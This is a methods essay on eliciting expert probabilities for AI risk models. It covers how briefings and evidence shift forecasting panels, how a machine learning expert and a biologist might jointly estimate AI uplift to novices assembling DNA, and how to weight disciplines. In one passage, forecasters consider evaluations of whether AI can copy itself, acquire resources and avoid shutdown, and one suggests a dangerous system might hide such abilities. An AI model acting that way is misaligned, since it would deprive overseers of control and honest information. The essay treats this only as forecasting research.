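The word "proponent" means different things in the two sets of guidance. In the seismic guidelines, a proponent argues for a model and has no part in the estimate. Under the 2024 guidance, proponent experts, usually four to six of them, make the estimates, and the technical integrators combine their answers. An organiser who recruited proponents by the seismic definition and then followed the 2024 steps would ask committed advocates for the probabilities.

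The new guidance also handles disagreement differently. When the experts' answers are too far apart for a single distribution to describe well, the organisers should report each view separately, with the reasons for it, so that a modeller can run the risk model with each one. For the novice node, this might mean one result that assumes the main barrier is hands-on skill and another that assumes the main barrier is bad advice. The modeller could then see whether the disagreement affects the decision before choosing how to average the views.

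The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also says that elicitation may not be the best option when there aren't enough experts to form a panel that represents the technical community. That could rule out elicitation for some questions about AI, at least if panelists must be experts in both machine learning and the relevant domain. The shortage matters less if the integrators can come from separate fields and learn from the presentations. Whether that works depends on how much people change their estimates after hearing evidence from outside their field.

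Perhaps the most useful addition for AI is for the experts to say how long their judgment will remain valid and what would require an update. They discuss this in the first workshop and return to it in the third. In the DNA example, the integrators could say that their estimate holds until a new system gives workable plans to more than 80 out of 100 novices, or until a trial finds a bench success rate outside 20% to 40%. A date alone wouldn't work well, because nobody knows when a much better system will appear. An evaluator could check the first condition soon after a new system's release by giving the system the questions that novices typed in 2025 and having a biologist judge the plans.

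## How far outside information moves a panel

Integrators from separate fields have to learn from specialists, so a modeller needs to know how far what specialists say moves estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has run three studies in which people gave probabilities, learned something new and answered again. In one they saw a measured result, and in the other two they mostly heard arguments. The measured result had the clearest effect, but in all three it is hard to tell what changed people's minds.

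### A measured result

Three months after the first survey about the wet-laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters its result, showed them each other's forecasts and asked for new estimates. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 responded. For a 2026 repeat of the trial, the middle half of their estimates of the success rate with AI now ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. The median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but those estimates also moved closer together.

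Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial result and the other forecasts together produced the greater consensus. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, because everyone saw both. Three months of other news had also passed, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing either.

Forecasters' estimates can converge just because they copy each other. Suppose five forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%. After seeing each other's estimates, each moves halfway to the median on a log scale. The new estimates are about 0.05%, 0.17%, 0.3%, 0.55% and 0.95%. The ratio of the highest to the lowest falls from 300 to about 17, although nobody has learned anything about outbreaks.

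In that example, though, as many people raise their estimates as lower them, and the median stays the same. In the survey, 26 people lowered their estimates and nine raised them. If both directions had been equally likely, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The obvious explanation is that the trial result pushed the estimates down.

Of the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's result, six (40%) lowered their outbreak estimate, the same share as among the other 50. If surprise at the result had driven the changes, the accurate group should have moved less, because they had the least to learn from it. Perhaps finding out that they had been nearly right made them trust their low estimates more, or perhaps they reacted to the other forecasts, but 15 people are too few to tell.

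The institute could have separated these effects by randomly dividing the returning forecasters into four groups. One would have seen only the trial result, one only the other forecasts, one both, and one neither. Each group would have had only about 16 people, but comparing each person's answer with their own earlier one would have removed much of the wide variation between people.

### Four months of argument

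In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. They first worked alone, then debated in teams and wrote up the best case for the team's median, along with the cases for higher and lower numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but that neither side "materially moved the other's views". The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

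Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the final medians:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Debated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% | Yes |
| A pathogen nobody engineered does so | 3.63% | 8.14% | Yes |
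| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% | No |
| A natural pathogen does so | 1% | 0.85% | No |
| An engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | No |
| A natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | No |

On the two debated questions, the experts' medians were still more than twice the superforecasters' at the end. The organisers kept the other four questions out of the debate because written reasoning about them might have given someone dangerous ideas. Participants answered those four in surveys before and after the tournament, so the changes in their answers can't show what effect direct argument would have had.

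The two surveys show how much estimates can drift without a briefing on extinction. Both groups' medians for extinction by a natural pathogen fell roughly tenfold. For an engineered pathogen, the superforecasters' median fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly, so the groups ended further apart. If an organiser had briefed them on extinction between the surveys, the organiser would probably have credited the briefing with the change. Part of the drift may have come from the debates on related questions, and part from dropout, since only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the second survey.

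Persuading a panel that one route to disaster is unlikely may also do little to change its estimate of the total risk. The experts' median forecast was that no bioweapon attack before 2050 would kill 100,000 people, while the superforecasters' medians were slightly above zero. Yet the experts put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen a hundred times higher than the superforecasters did. The experts already thought large attacks were unlikely, so arguing that point to them might not have lowered their extinction estimate. Williams suggests that one or both groups didn't connect their overall estimates to the specific routes, or that the experts had in mind routes that the tournament's questions didn't cover.

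Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a simpler explanation for the lack of movement from Peter McCluskey, one of the tournament's superforecasters more worried about AI. He had not noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, and he thought participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread too thinly over 59 questions.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

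The institute's next study dealt with both complaints by concentrating on one question, which was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse that humanity never recovers from) by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

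The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The group worried about AI had 11 members, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They also argued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

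The skeptics also got extra briefings. They read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Most also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy.

After all this, the skeptics' median had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Lack of understanding doesn't seem to be the reason, because each side could summarise the other's main arguments well. The participants also gave reasons for their own changes, and many of these had little to do with anything they heard in the project:

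| Group | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60% | 30% | The public and politicians had begun to take AI risk seriously |
| Worried | 22.9% | 17.5% | Humans had wiped out related species less often than this person thought |
| Skeptical | 3% | 2% | Went up after a discussion and hearing a colleague's higher estimate, then down because regulation might slow AI |
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.02% | Went down for no stated reason, then doubled because most people were higher |
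| Skeptical | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | Corrected a typing error |

GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited the political response to AI. The typing error was the largest proportional change in the study, a thousandfold increase.

How much the groups converged also depends on the measure. In percentage points, the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. In log-odds, where doubling small odds counts as much as doubling large ones, it shrank by only about 8%. The skeptics' median rose, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

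Scientists who test their theories against a rival's don't often adopt the rival's view either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of these scholars described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

In theory, more of the panelists should have converged. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot disagree once they all know each other's probabilities and know that everyone is rational. Real panels don't meet these conditions. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups had different starting beliefs and distrusted each other's way of reasoning. Of all the possible future events, the median skeptic would learn the most from superforecasters becoming worried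 about AI, and would learn nothing from leading AI alignment researchers halving their own estimates.

One-sided briefings by well-informed outsiders barely changed the views of the skeptics who heard them. This somewhat eases the worry that a persuasive speaker could take over a panel. But the institute had picked these skeptics because they already held a firm view, and most had spent the previous summer arguing about it. A virologist who has never thought much about language models has no firm view to defend and may be far easier to persuade.

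### What a briefer controls

A briefing can both inform a panel and capture it. It informs the panel to the extent that members change their estimates because of evidence that would have persuaded them regardless of who presented it or in what order. It captures the panel to the extent that the change depends on the speaker or the presentation.

The choice of examples matters most, because a panel outside its own field doesn't know what the briefer left out. Someone briefing biologists could cite the finding by Zhang and colleagues that AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, or the wet-laboratory trial in which slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. Both are accurate, but biologists would probably give very different estimates depending on which one they heard.

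Someone also has to decide which past cases count, and that decision partly determines the answer before the panel sees any data. Most teams in the 2022 tournament counted only bioweapon attacks that had caused the specified number of deaths, which gave a historical rate of zero for most of the questions. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases where a group would have used such a weapon if it could have obtained one.

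People correct poorly for missing evidence even when they know it is missing. In a 1996 study by Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky, participants read the arguments in legal disputes and predicted how jurors would vote. Those who read only one side's arguments leaned towards that side, although they knew there was another. They were also more confident than people who had read both.

Order matters partly because the first number people hear can become an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic experiment in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. A benchmark score at the start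 of a briefing may well have a stronger effect, because it looks relevant, while the wheel's number was obviously irrelevant.

A briefer's confidence can itself be evidence. One of the skeptics raised an estimate partly after learning how worried some of AI's own developers were, which is reasonable if the developers know something the skeptic doesn't. But a listener who can't follow the technical argument can judge only the speaker's manner, and may trust a careless specialist over a careful one who keeps mentioning exceptions. Giving the panel each briefer's record on earlier predictions, if there is one, would help.

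Demonstrations of an AI system seem likely to change the estimates of people who distrust theory. Two of the skeptics, at 0.02% and 0.5%, said they would raise their estimates to 5% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But the same finding would have lowered one worried participant's estimate from 60% to 3%, because he thought that only a system on our side would openly show such abilities. Since one demonstration can move people in opposite directions, it can widen a panel's disagreement, and the organisers should ask what each person concluded from it.

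A demonstration can also easily mislead a panel. Suppose an AI system gives a novice a workable laboratory plan 20% of the time. A briefer who records ten attempts has an 89% chance of having at least one success to show. The panel should choose the test questions itself and see every attempt. It also needs to know whether the person typing the questions was a novice.

A panel usually can't check claims from outside its field. One skeptic, asked about the price of computing power, wrote, "I’m operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". Panelists in that position can trust outside claims too much or too little. Some skeptics suspected that safety organisations had an incentive to report dangerous abilities whether or not they had found them. Ignoring AI specialists can also lead to mistakes. The institute's first biorisk panel didn't expect certain AI capabilities before 2030,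 but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* says that some had already arrived.

Experiments with chatbots give mixed evidence on how much it matters who makes a claim. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations reduced belief even when people thought the AI was human, so the facts seem to account for much of the effect. In the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its position. This is only a correlation, and they may have guessed that it was an AI because they agreed with it. A panel's organiser can't assume that a claim will have the same effect whoever makes it.

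### A briefing whose influence can be measured

Suppose a panel of 12 biologists has to estimate how many of 100 novices would assemble DNA correctly in eight weeks with a current AI system. They know the laboratory work but need outsiders to tell them about the AI. The organisers could proceed as follows:

1. Each biologist privately estimates the node, and also a comparison quantity that the briefing won't cover, such as the success rate of novices without AI at some other task.
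2. Everyone spends an hour with the same short evidence pack and estimates both again.
3. Two briefers who disagree about how much AI helps each submit a numbered list of claims with the evidence for each. Each briefer can challenge the other's list. Neither gives an estimate.
4. The organisers randomly choose which half of the panel hears which briefer first. Everyone makes a private estimate after each briefing.
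5. After each briefing, the biologists write down which numbered claims moved them, in which direction and by roughly how much, and whether they could have checked the claim themselves.
6. Only then do they see each other's estimates and revise their own. They discuss the question afterwards and give a final estimate.

The briefers here are more like the proponents in a seismic study than its impartial resource experts. A panel that can't check the evidence itself needs someone with the knowledge and motive to challenge that evidence.

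The second step is there because people change their answers just by thinking for longer. In the adversarial collaboration, participants spent about ten minutes on a question about AI systems killing increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and later spent about an hour on it. At first, this was one of the events that would most have increased the worried group's estimates of catastrophe. After the hour, their median answer was that it would lower them. If they had been briefed between the two answers, the briefing would have appeared to cause the change.

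If the panel's estimate of the comparison quantity moves as much as its estimate for the node, the cause is probably something other than the briefing.

With invented numbers, the average estimates might look like this:

| Successes out of 100 | At the start | After reading | After the first briefer | After the second briefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard "AI helps a lot" first | 20 | 22 | 38 | 30 |
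| Heard "AI helps little" first | 20 | 22 | 16 | 22 |

Both halves have now heard the same claims, but their estimates differ by eight because they heard them in a different order. This effect is twice as large as that of the two briefings together, which moved the panel's average from 22 to 26. With only one briefer, the modeller would have used either 38 or 16, depending on whom the organisers had invited (see the column headed "After the first briefer").

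With six people in each half, some of the difference could be luck. The organisers can reverse the order for the next node, so that everyone hears each side first about half the time, and combine the results from several nodes. They could also ask the two briefers to present each other's claims to a second panel, which would show how much depends on the speaker. They should decide in advance whether to measure changes in points or in log-odds, since the adversarial collaboration looks more than twice as successful on one scale as on the other.

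The record of claims relies on panelists knowing what changed their estimates, and often they don't. A partial check is to withhold each claim from a few randomly chosen panelists in the first briefing and show it to them later. If a claim that everyone calls decisive doesn't change those panelists' estimates when they see it, something else caused the shift attributed to it.

Another check is to compare how far forecasters move with how far they predicted they would. Parry and colleagues explain that, in the wet-laboratory survey, Active Site wanted forecasters to say beforehand how different trial results would change their estimates of biological risk. Suppose a biologist says that a particular result would move her estimate from 22 to 25, but she goes to 35 after a briefer presents it. The briefer may have explained why the result matters, or may simply have been persuasive, and the organisers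 can ask her which. She could also have been wrong about how she would react. Participants in the adversarial collaboration often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but several then made large changes because politicians had started paying attention to AI.

Six private estimates per person for each node are far too many in a model with fifty nodes, so this procedure only makes sense for the few nodes that affect the result most. Repeated questions may also make people cling to their first answer. The organisers can reduce this a little by hiding people's earlier numbers from them.

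These measures don't show whether the briefing made the estimates more accurate. In the example, if a trial later found 18 successes, the biologists' estimates would have been closer before the briefing than after it. Organisers should therefore keep the first estimates and score them as well as the final ones whenever a result comes in.

The record is also useful even if nobody runs that trial. For example, the reanalysis of the 2025 trial cut the number of participants who seemed to have a workable DNA plan from 56 to 29. A panel briefed on the first figure would have blamed too many failures on poor laboratory skills. If the organisers had a record of who relied on that figure, they could give those people the corrected one and ask them to estimate again.

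## One estimate from a machine learning expert and a domain scientist

In paired elicitation, a machine learning expert and a domain scientist question each other about one node until each understands what the other knows. They then sign a single probability distribution that both are prepared to defend. This differs from a briefing, in which information goes only from the specialists to the people who estimate. The main advantage of pairing is that neither person has to be an expert in both fields. SaferAI found such experts hard to recruit.

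No published AI risk study appears to have used this design. Murray and colleagues come fairly close, since their superforecasters probe the experts' reasoning, but everyone still estimates alone. Righetti interviewed biology and biosecurity experts and combined their answers with case studies and a forecasting survey, but he built the model himself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, let people rate only the kinds of risk they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 raters for each. That keeps people from guessing outside their field, but it doesn't help with questions that need expertise in two fields.

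The evidence for and against pairing therefore comes from psychological research on how two people combine what they see and how small groups pool what they know.

### Pairs who saw the same thing

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested pairs of people on a simple visual task. The partners saw two displays, one after the other, each showing six striped patches in a ring for less than a tenth of a second. In one display, one patch had slightly more contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. If the partners disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer, and then they learned whether it was right. From many such trials, the researchers calculated each person's sensitivity, s, which is higher for people who can reliably detect smaller contrast differences. They calculated the pair's sensitivity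 in the same way from its joint answers.

They then compared four models of what partners might pass on to each other. The last two columns are worked examples for a better partner with a sensitivity of 1.

| What the partners pass on | Sensitivity of the pair | Weaker partner at 0.8 | Weaker partner at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their choices, with a coin flip to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
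| Only their choices, but they learn over time whom to follow | The larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How confident each of them is | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| What each of them saw and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

To derive the third formula, suppose the true contrast difference is d. Each person's impression of it is d plus random noise, and their sensitivity, s, is 1 divided by the typical size of that noise. Their confidence is their impression divided by the same typical size, so it averages s × d, and its random part has a typical size of 1. When two people go with whoever is more confident, they are in effect adding their confidences, with a minus sign if they favour different displays. The sum averages (s₁ + s₂) × d, and its random part has a typical size of √2 because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing the average by √2 gives (s₁ + s₂) / √2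 × d, so the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* expresses this as a multiple of the stronger partner's sensitivity. The multiple is (1 + r) / √2, where r is the weaker partner's sensitivity divided by the stronger's. It exceeds 1 only when r is more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that, the stronger partner would do better alone, because the weaker partner's confidence adds as much noise to the sum as the stronger partner's but much less information.

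The results fitted this model. Fifteen pairs with similar sensitivities did better together than the better partner did alone. In a second experiment with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display on randomly chosen trials. On those trials, the pairs did no better on average than the better partner alone, and most of the pairs below the 0.4 mark did worse. If the partners had passed on everything they saw, as in the last row of the table, even a weak partner would have helped a little.

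Two further experiments tested discussion and feedback separately. Fourteen pairs who learned the right answers but could share only their choices did no better than their better member. Eleven pairs who talked but never learned the right answers still improved. This is encouraging for risk modelling, where hardly anyone learns the right answer.

### Groups who knew different things

The partners in Bahrami's study saw the same display. In "hidden profile" experiments, researchers instead give each group member different facts, chosen so that everyone initially leans towards the wrong answer and the group can identify the right one only by combining them.

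Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read all of these points. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each person, so the four members together still had the complete description of A.

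With full information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A. When the facts were divided among the members, only 18% of the 38 groups did, although the organisers had warned everyone that their colleagues might know things they didn't. Among students with partial information, support for A fell slightly after discussion, from 25% to 20% in one version of the experiment and from 21% to 17% in the other. These students also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion, most of which they had read beforehand.

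According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden. (If 80% of fully informed groups choose correctly, then 10% of hidden-profile groups do if "eight times" refers to rates, and 33% if it refers to odds.) In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on information that every member had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed information that a single member had.

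Groups discuss shared facts more partly because more people can bring them up. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning a fact they know. If all four know it, the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If only one knows it, the chance is 30%. In a pair, the same calculation gives 51% and 30%, so the bias should be milder but still present. In the meta-analysis, larger groups also spent a greater share of their discussion on common knowledge. Neither the calculation nor this finding is a test of pairs, but together they are a reason to prefer two people to eight.

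People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already think. Stasser and Titus expected groups to find A's merits more often if their members disagreed at the start, but such groups did not. The seven groups with partial information that chose A all included at least two people who already preferred it. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) nevertheless argues that dissent improves such decisions. Both could be right if disagreement helps mainly when somebody already leans towards the correct answer and so has a reason to bring up the facts for it.

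### Why facts matter more than confidence here

A machine learning expert and a biologist are in the second situation. Each has seen things the other hasn't, so if they only compare how sure they are, they can go wrong even if both judge their own confidence perfectly.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person sees two facts against one and leans towards guilty, so weighting their votes by confidence gives a guilty verdict. If they share everything they know, they have three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones.

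The same thing happens with probabilities. In the 2025 wet-laboratory trial, 38% of the AI group had a workable plan for assembling DNA, and 41% of those people succeeded. Suppose that before a new trial, the machine learning expert knows that the current AI system would give 76% of novices a workable plan, and the biologist knows that better equipment would raise the success rate among people with a workable plan to 60%. Each assumes that nothing else has changed, so the machine learning expert estimates 0.76 × 41%, or 31%, and the biologist estimates 0.38 × 60%, or 23%. Using both facts gives 0.76 × 60%, or 46%, which is higher than any weighted average of their two estimates.

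An organiser can't apply the 0.41 limit directly, because nobody can measure an expert's sensitivity on a question that has never had an answer. The limit exists because the partners passed on only their confidence, and in the visual task they could hardly do anything else. Bahrami and colleagues never saw a pair report the contrast and its reliability separately. Two experts can do that easily. For example, one can report that the system gave a workable plan in 85 out of 100 tests, and also say who wrote the test questions. Exchanging evidence this way is closer to the last row of the table, where a weaker partner never does any harm.

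The limit is still a useful warning about opinions. The machine learning expert's sensitivity may be well below 0.41 of the biologist's on questions about laboratory work, and the reverse is probably true for the AI system's behaviour. Each expert's judgement should count most on the facts of their own field. They need to discuss as equals only how those facts interact.

The DNA example is separable, so a modeller could have collected the two facts by email. Pairing the experts is worth the effort for an interacting node.

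### A session on the novice node

Suppose a modeller wants to know how many of 100 novices like those in the 2025 trial would assemble DNA correctly within eight weeks if they used a current AI system. The organisers pair a biologist who teaches beginners with someone who runs tests of that system with ordinary users. The numbers below are invented.

The two have probably never met, which can affect how well they combine what they know. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, because they tended to add up their opinions, whereas groups that included people who knew each other did best when some members had clues that others lacked, because they pooled their information. An organiser could therefore have the pair practise on a node with a known answer that neither has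 seen. This gives them some experience of working together and lets the organiser score their answer.

Each expert begins the session by making a private estimate. The machine learning expert expects 45 successes, with an 80% range of 30 to 65, because the system gave a workable plan in 85 out of 100 tests. The biologist expects 15, with a range of 8 to 25, because that was roughly the result of the 2025 trial and she doubts that a new model changes much.

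Before they talk, each writes down the facts they think the other lacks. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* reports that people mention more of what only they know if someone has asked them to recall relevant information before the meeting, and if they know each other's expertise. Writing also helps with memory. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list information overload and biased recall among the reasons groups fail at these tasks. Stasser and Titus had taken the candidates' descriptions away before the discussion, so participants had to rely on memory.

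The machine learning expert's list might include:

- Specialists wrote the 100 test questions, and they included all the relevant details.
- The system reads photographs less reliably than text.
- If a user says that a step went well, the system usually believes it.

And the biologist's:

- A failed attempt often looks the same whatever caused it.
- Beginners rarely write down what they did, so they can't report it later.
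- There is time for about five attempts in eight weeks.

Each then restates the other's list in their own words and asks about anything surprising. The biologist's second point is something a machine learning expert would never think to ask about, and it makes the expert's first point look much more important.

Next they read transcripts of novices using the system, which should take up the largest part of the session. A third person picks the transcripts at random so that neither partner can choose convenient ones. If nobody has run a trial with the current system, the organisers can pay a few students to attempt the task with it. Feeding it the 2025 participants' messages is cheaper but works properly only for the first message in each conversation, because later messages respond to an older system's answers.

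The pair reads 12 conversations in which a novice reports a failed attempt. At each report they stop before reading the system's reply, and the biologist says what she would need to know to find the cause. In eight of the 12, the novice has left out that detail, and the machine learning expert can't tell that anything is missing. The biologist doesn't know whether the replies are typical or lucky, so the machine learning expert runs each of the eight messages five more times. The system asks for the missing detail in 14 of the 40 runs and guesses a cause in the other 26. Neither expert could have produced the figure of 14 in 40 alone, and it is a much better guide to what novices would get than 85 out of 100.

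They go back to separate rooms and revise their estimates privately.

| | Machine learning expert | Biologist |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 45 (30 to 65) | 15 (8 to 25) |
| Revised estimate | 28 (15 to 50) | 22 (12 to 35) |

The biologist has raised her estimate because the plans in the transcripts were better than she expected, and the machine learning expert has lowered theirs because details were missing.

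Finally, they agree on a distribution. Their best guess is 25, but the experiments give little guidance on how wide the range should be. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* points out that the confidence-sharing model predicts how accurate a pair's choices will be, but not how confident the pair should be in them. A cautious rule is to keep the lower of the two low values and the higher of the two high ones, unless the partners can name a fact that rules out one of those values. That gives a range of 12 to 50.

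They also write down what they still disagree about. The machine learning expert thinks novices will soon learn which details to give, and the biologist thinks most won't be able to give them because they didn't record them at the time. If the logs of a real trial showed most failure reports to be complete by the fourth week, the biologist would raise her estimate to 30. If few were complete, the machine learning expert would lower his to 20. The modeller receives this note, all four private estimates and the signed distribution.

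### When one partner gives way

An estimate signed by two people may reflect the opinion of only one. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes studies by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence even when it misled them, and so did worse than individuals. This is a particular danger when each partner is a layman in the other's field. The biologist should defer to the machine learning expert about how often the system asks for missing details, but may easily go on to defer about the number of successful novices, on which the machine learning expert has no special authority.

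Partners also tend to adjust to each other. The same paper reports that pairs gained more accuracy when their language for expressing confidence converged more closely, which makes sense if both partners need to mean the same thing by "fairly sure". It also describes confidence matching, in which partners align how confident they say they are. If they match too closely, they will have about equal influence regardless of how much each knows.

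The partners' private first estimates allow a rough check on whether one of them dominated. The machine learning expert's influence is the distance from the biologist's first estimate to the joint estimate, divided by the distance between the two first estimates. Here it is (25 − 15) / (45 − 15), or one third. A single node shows very little, because one partner may have had better evidence. If the same person's influence is close to 1 on every node, including those that depend mostly on the other field, the organisers should ask why.

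They could also have each partner argue for the other's first estimate for ten minutes. This resembles devil's advocacy, in which someone must attack the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups that used devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The effect may be smaller when the hidden profile is harder to uncover. Swapping sides might cause less bad feeling, since neither partner has to attack the other.

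### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Two people can also agree too easily even when neither defers to the other. Both partners in the example have probably read the 2025 trial and seen the same benchmark scores, and they will keep mentioning these because both can discuss them. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for repetition. A result that each partner has mentioned three times may seem to them like six pieces of evidence.

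The partners may also agree on a number while expecting people to fail for different reasons. The organisers can test for this by privately asking each partner to divide the 75 expected failures by cause. Suppose the machine learning expert says that 15 people would never get a workable plan and 60 would fail at the bench, while the biologist says 50 and 25. Their agreement on 25 successes is then a coincidence. A better AI system could turn many of the biologist's expected failures into successes but few of the machine learning expert's, so their estimates would no longer match. The organisers should ask both partners to go back to the transcripts.

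The two experts may also lack the same knowledge, such as how novices react to repeated failure, and not notice that they are both guessing. The transcripts help somewhat because they show real people getting stuck.

The wording of the task may matter too. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) summarises a meta-analysis of 4,795 groups, which found that groups did better when solving problems with a correct answer than when seeking a consensus. So it's probably better to ask the pair what a trial would find than what they can both accept.

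### Why one pair isn't enough

Even a good session produces only one opinion. A modeller who had seen only one of the Cybench pilot's two discussion groups could not have known how much the result depended on who took part. With five pairs, the modeller can see how much the estimates vary. If the pairs sign estimates of 12, 20, 25, 30 and 55, a study with a single pair could have produced any one of those numbers.

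The pairs have to be independent, so they shouldn't talk to each other before signing, and they should read different transcripts. Suppose novices leave out the crucial detail in 70% of failure reports. The share in a random set of 12 will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. If all five pairs read the same 12, their estimates all share that error. If each pair reads its own 12, the share across all 60 will typically be off by only about 6 points. The pairs will disagree more, but their average should be more accurate.

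A session like the one above would take about three and a half hours, so five pairs would need 35 hours of expert time for one node. Like the measured briefing, paired sessions therefore suit only the few nodes that have a large effect on the result.

As with a briefing, the organisers should score the first estimates as well as the final one. The average of the two first estimates in the example is 30, which the organisers could have calculated without bringing the partners together. If, over several nodes, the signed estimates don't score clearly better than these averages, the experts' time would be better spent estimating more nodes separately.

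## Combining estimates when disagreement follows disciplinary lines

Averaging two partners' first estimates gives the biologist and the machine learning expert equal influence. In a larger panel, averaging gives each field influence in proportion to its number of members, which may depend mostly on who had time to take part. If the fields disagree, the average therefore depends partly on the panel's makeup.

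### Counting people or counting fields

The forecasts of the wet-laboratory trial show how much this can matter. The table uses only the superforecasters and the virologists, and replaces each person's forecast with their group's median. The superforecasters' median was 8% for novices with only the internet and 16% for those with AI, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%.

| Panel and weighting | Internet only | With AI |
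|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters and 17 virologists, weighted by person | 16% | 25% |
| Half the weight to each group | 19% | 28% |
| 17 superforecasters and 30 virologists, weighted by person | 22% | 31% |

Nobody changes their mind between the top row and the bottom one. The panel just has more virologists.

A median can move even further, because it tends to fall within the larger group. In the Cybench pilot, the last five answers for the hardest task were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, with a median of 70%. One more answer of 38% would have lowered the median to 54%, and two would have lowered it to 38%.

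Clemen and Winkler (1999) say the reason to use several experts is to obtain as much information as possible. By that standard, a thirtieth virologist adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the other 29. Suppose everyone's errors are equally large, any two people in the same group have errors with a correlation of 0.6, and errors in different groups are unrelated. By the formula used for the Cybench panel, averaging 30 people's estimates reduces the squared error to about 61% of one person's, and averaging 17 reduces it to about 62%. The most accurate weights are inversely proportional to these values, so each group should get almost exactly half the weight. If errors within a group were unrelated, the group of 30 should get 64%. Weighting by field is therefore the better default when people in a field share training and evidence.

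The superforecasters would get 39% of the weight if all 77 forecasters counted equally. With equal weight per field, they would get a third if biosecurity and virology were separate fields, and half if the two were combined. The organisers should decide what counts as a field before they see the estimates.

### Two kinds of average

Suppose two camps estimate the chance that a novice with AI completes some step. One camp thinks hands-on skill is the main barrier and says 0.05, while the other says 0.40. The linear pool is the ordinary weighted average:

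0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.225

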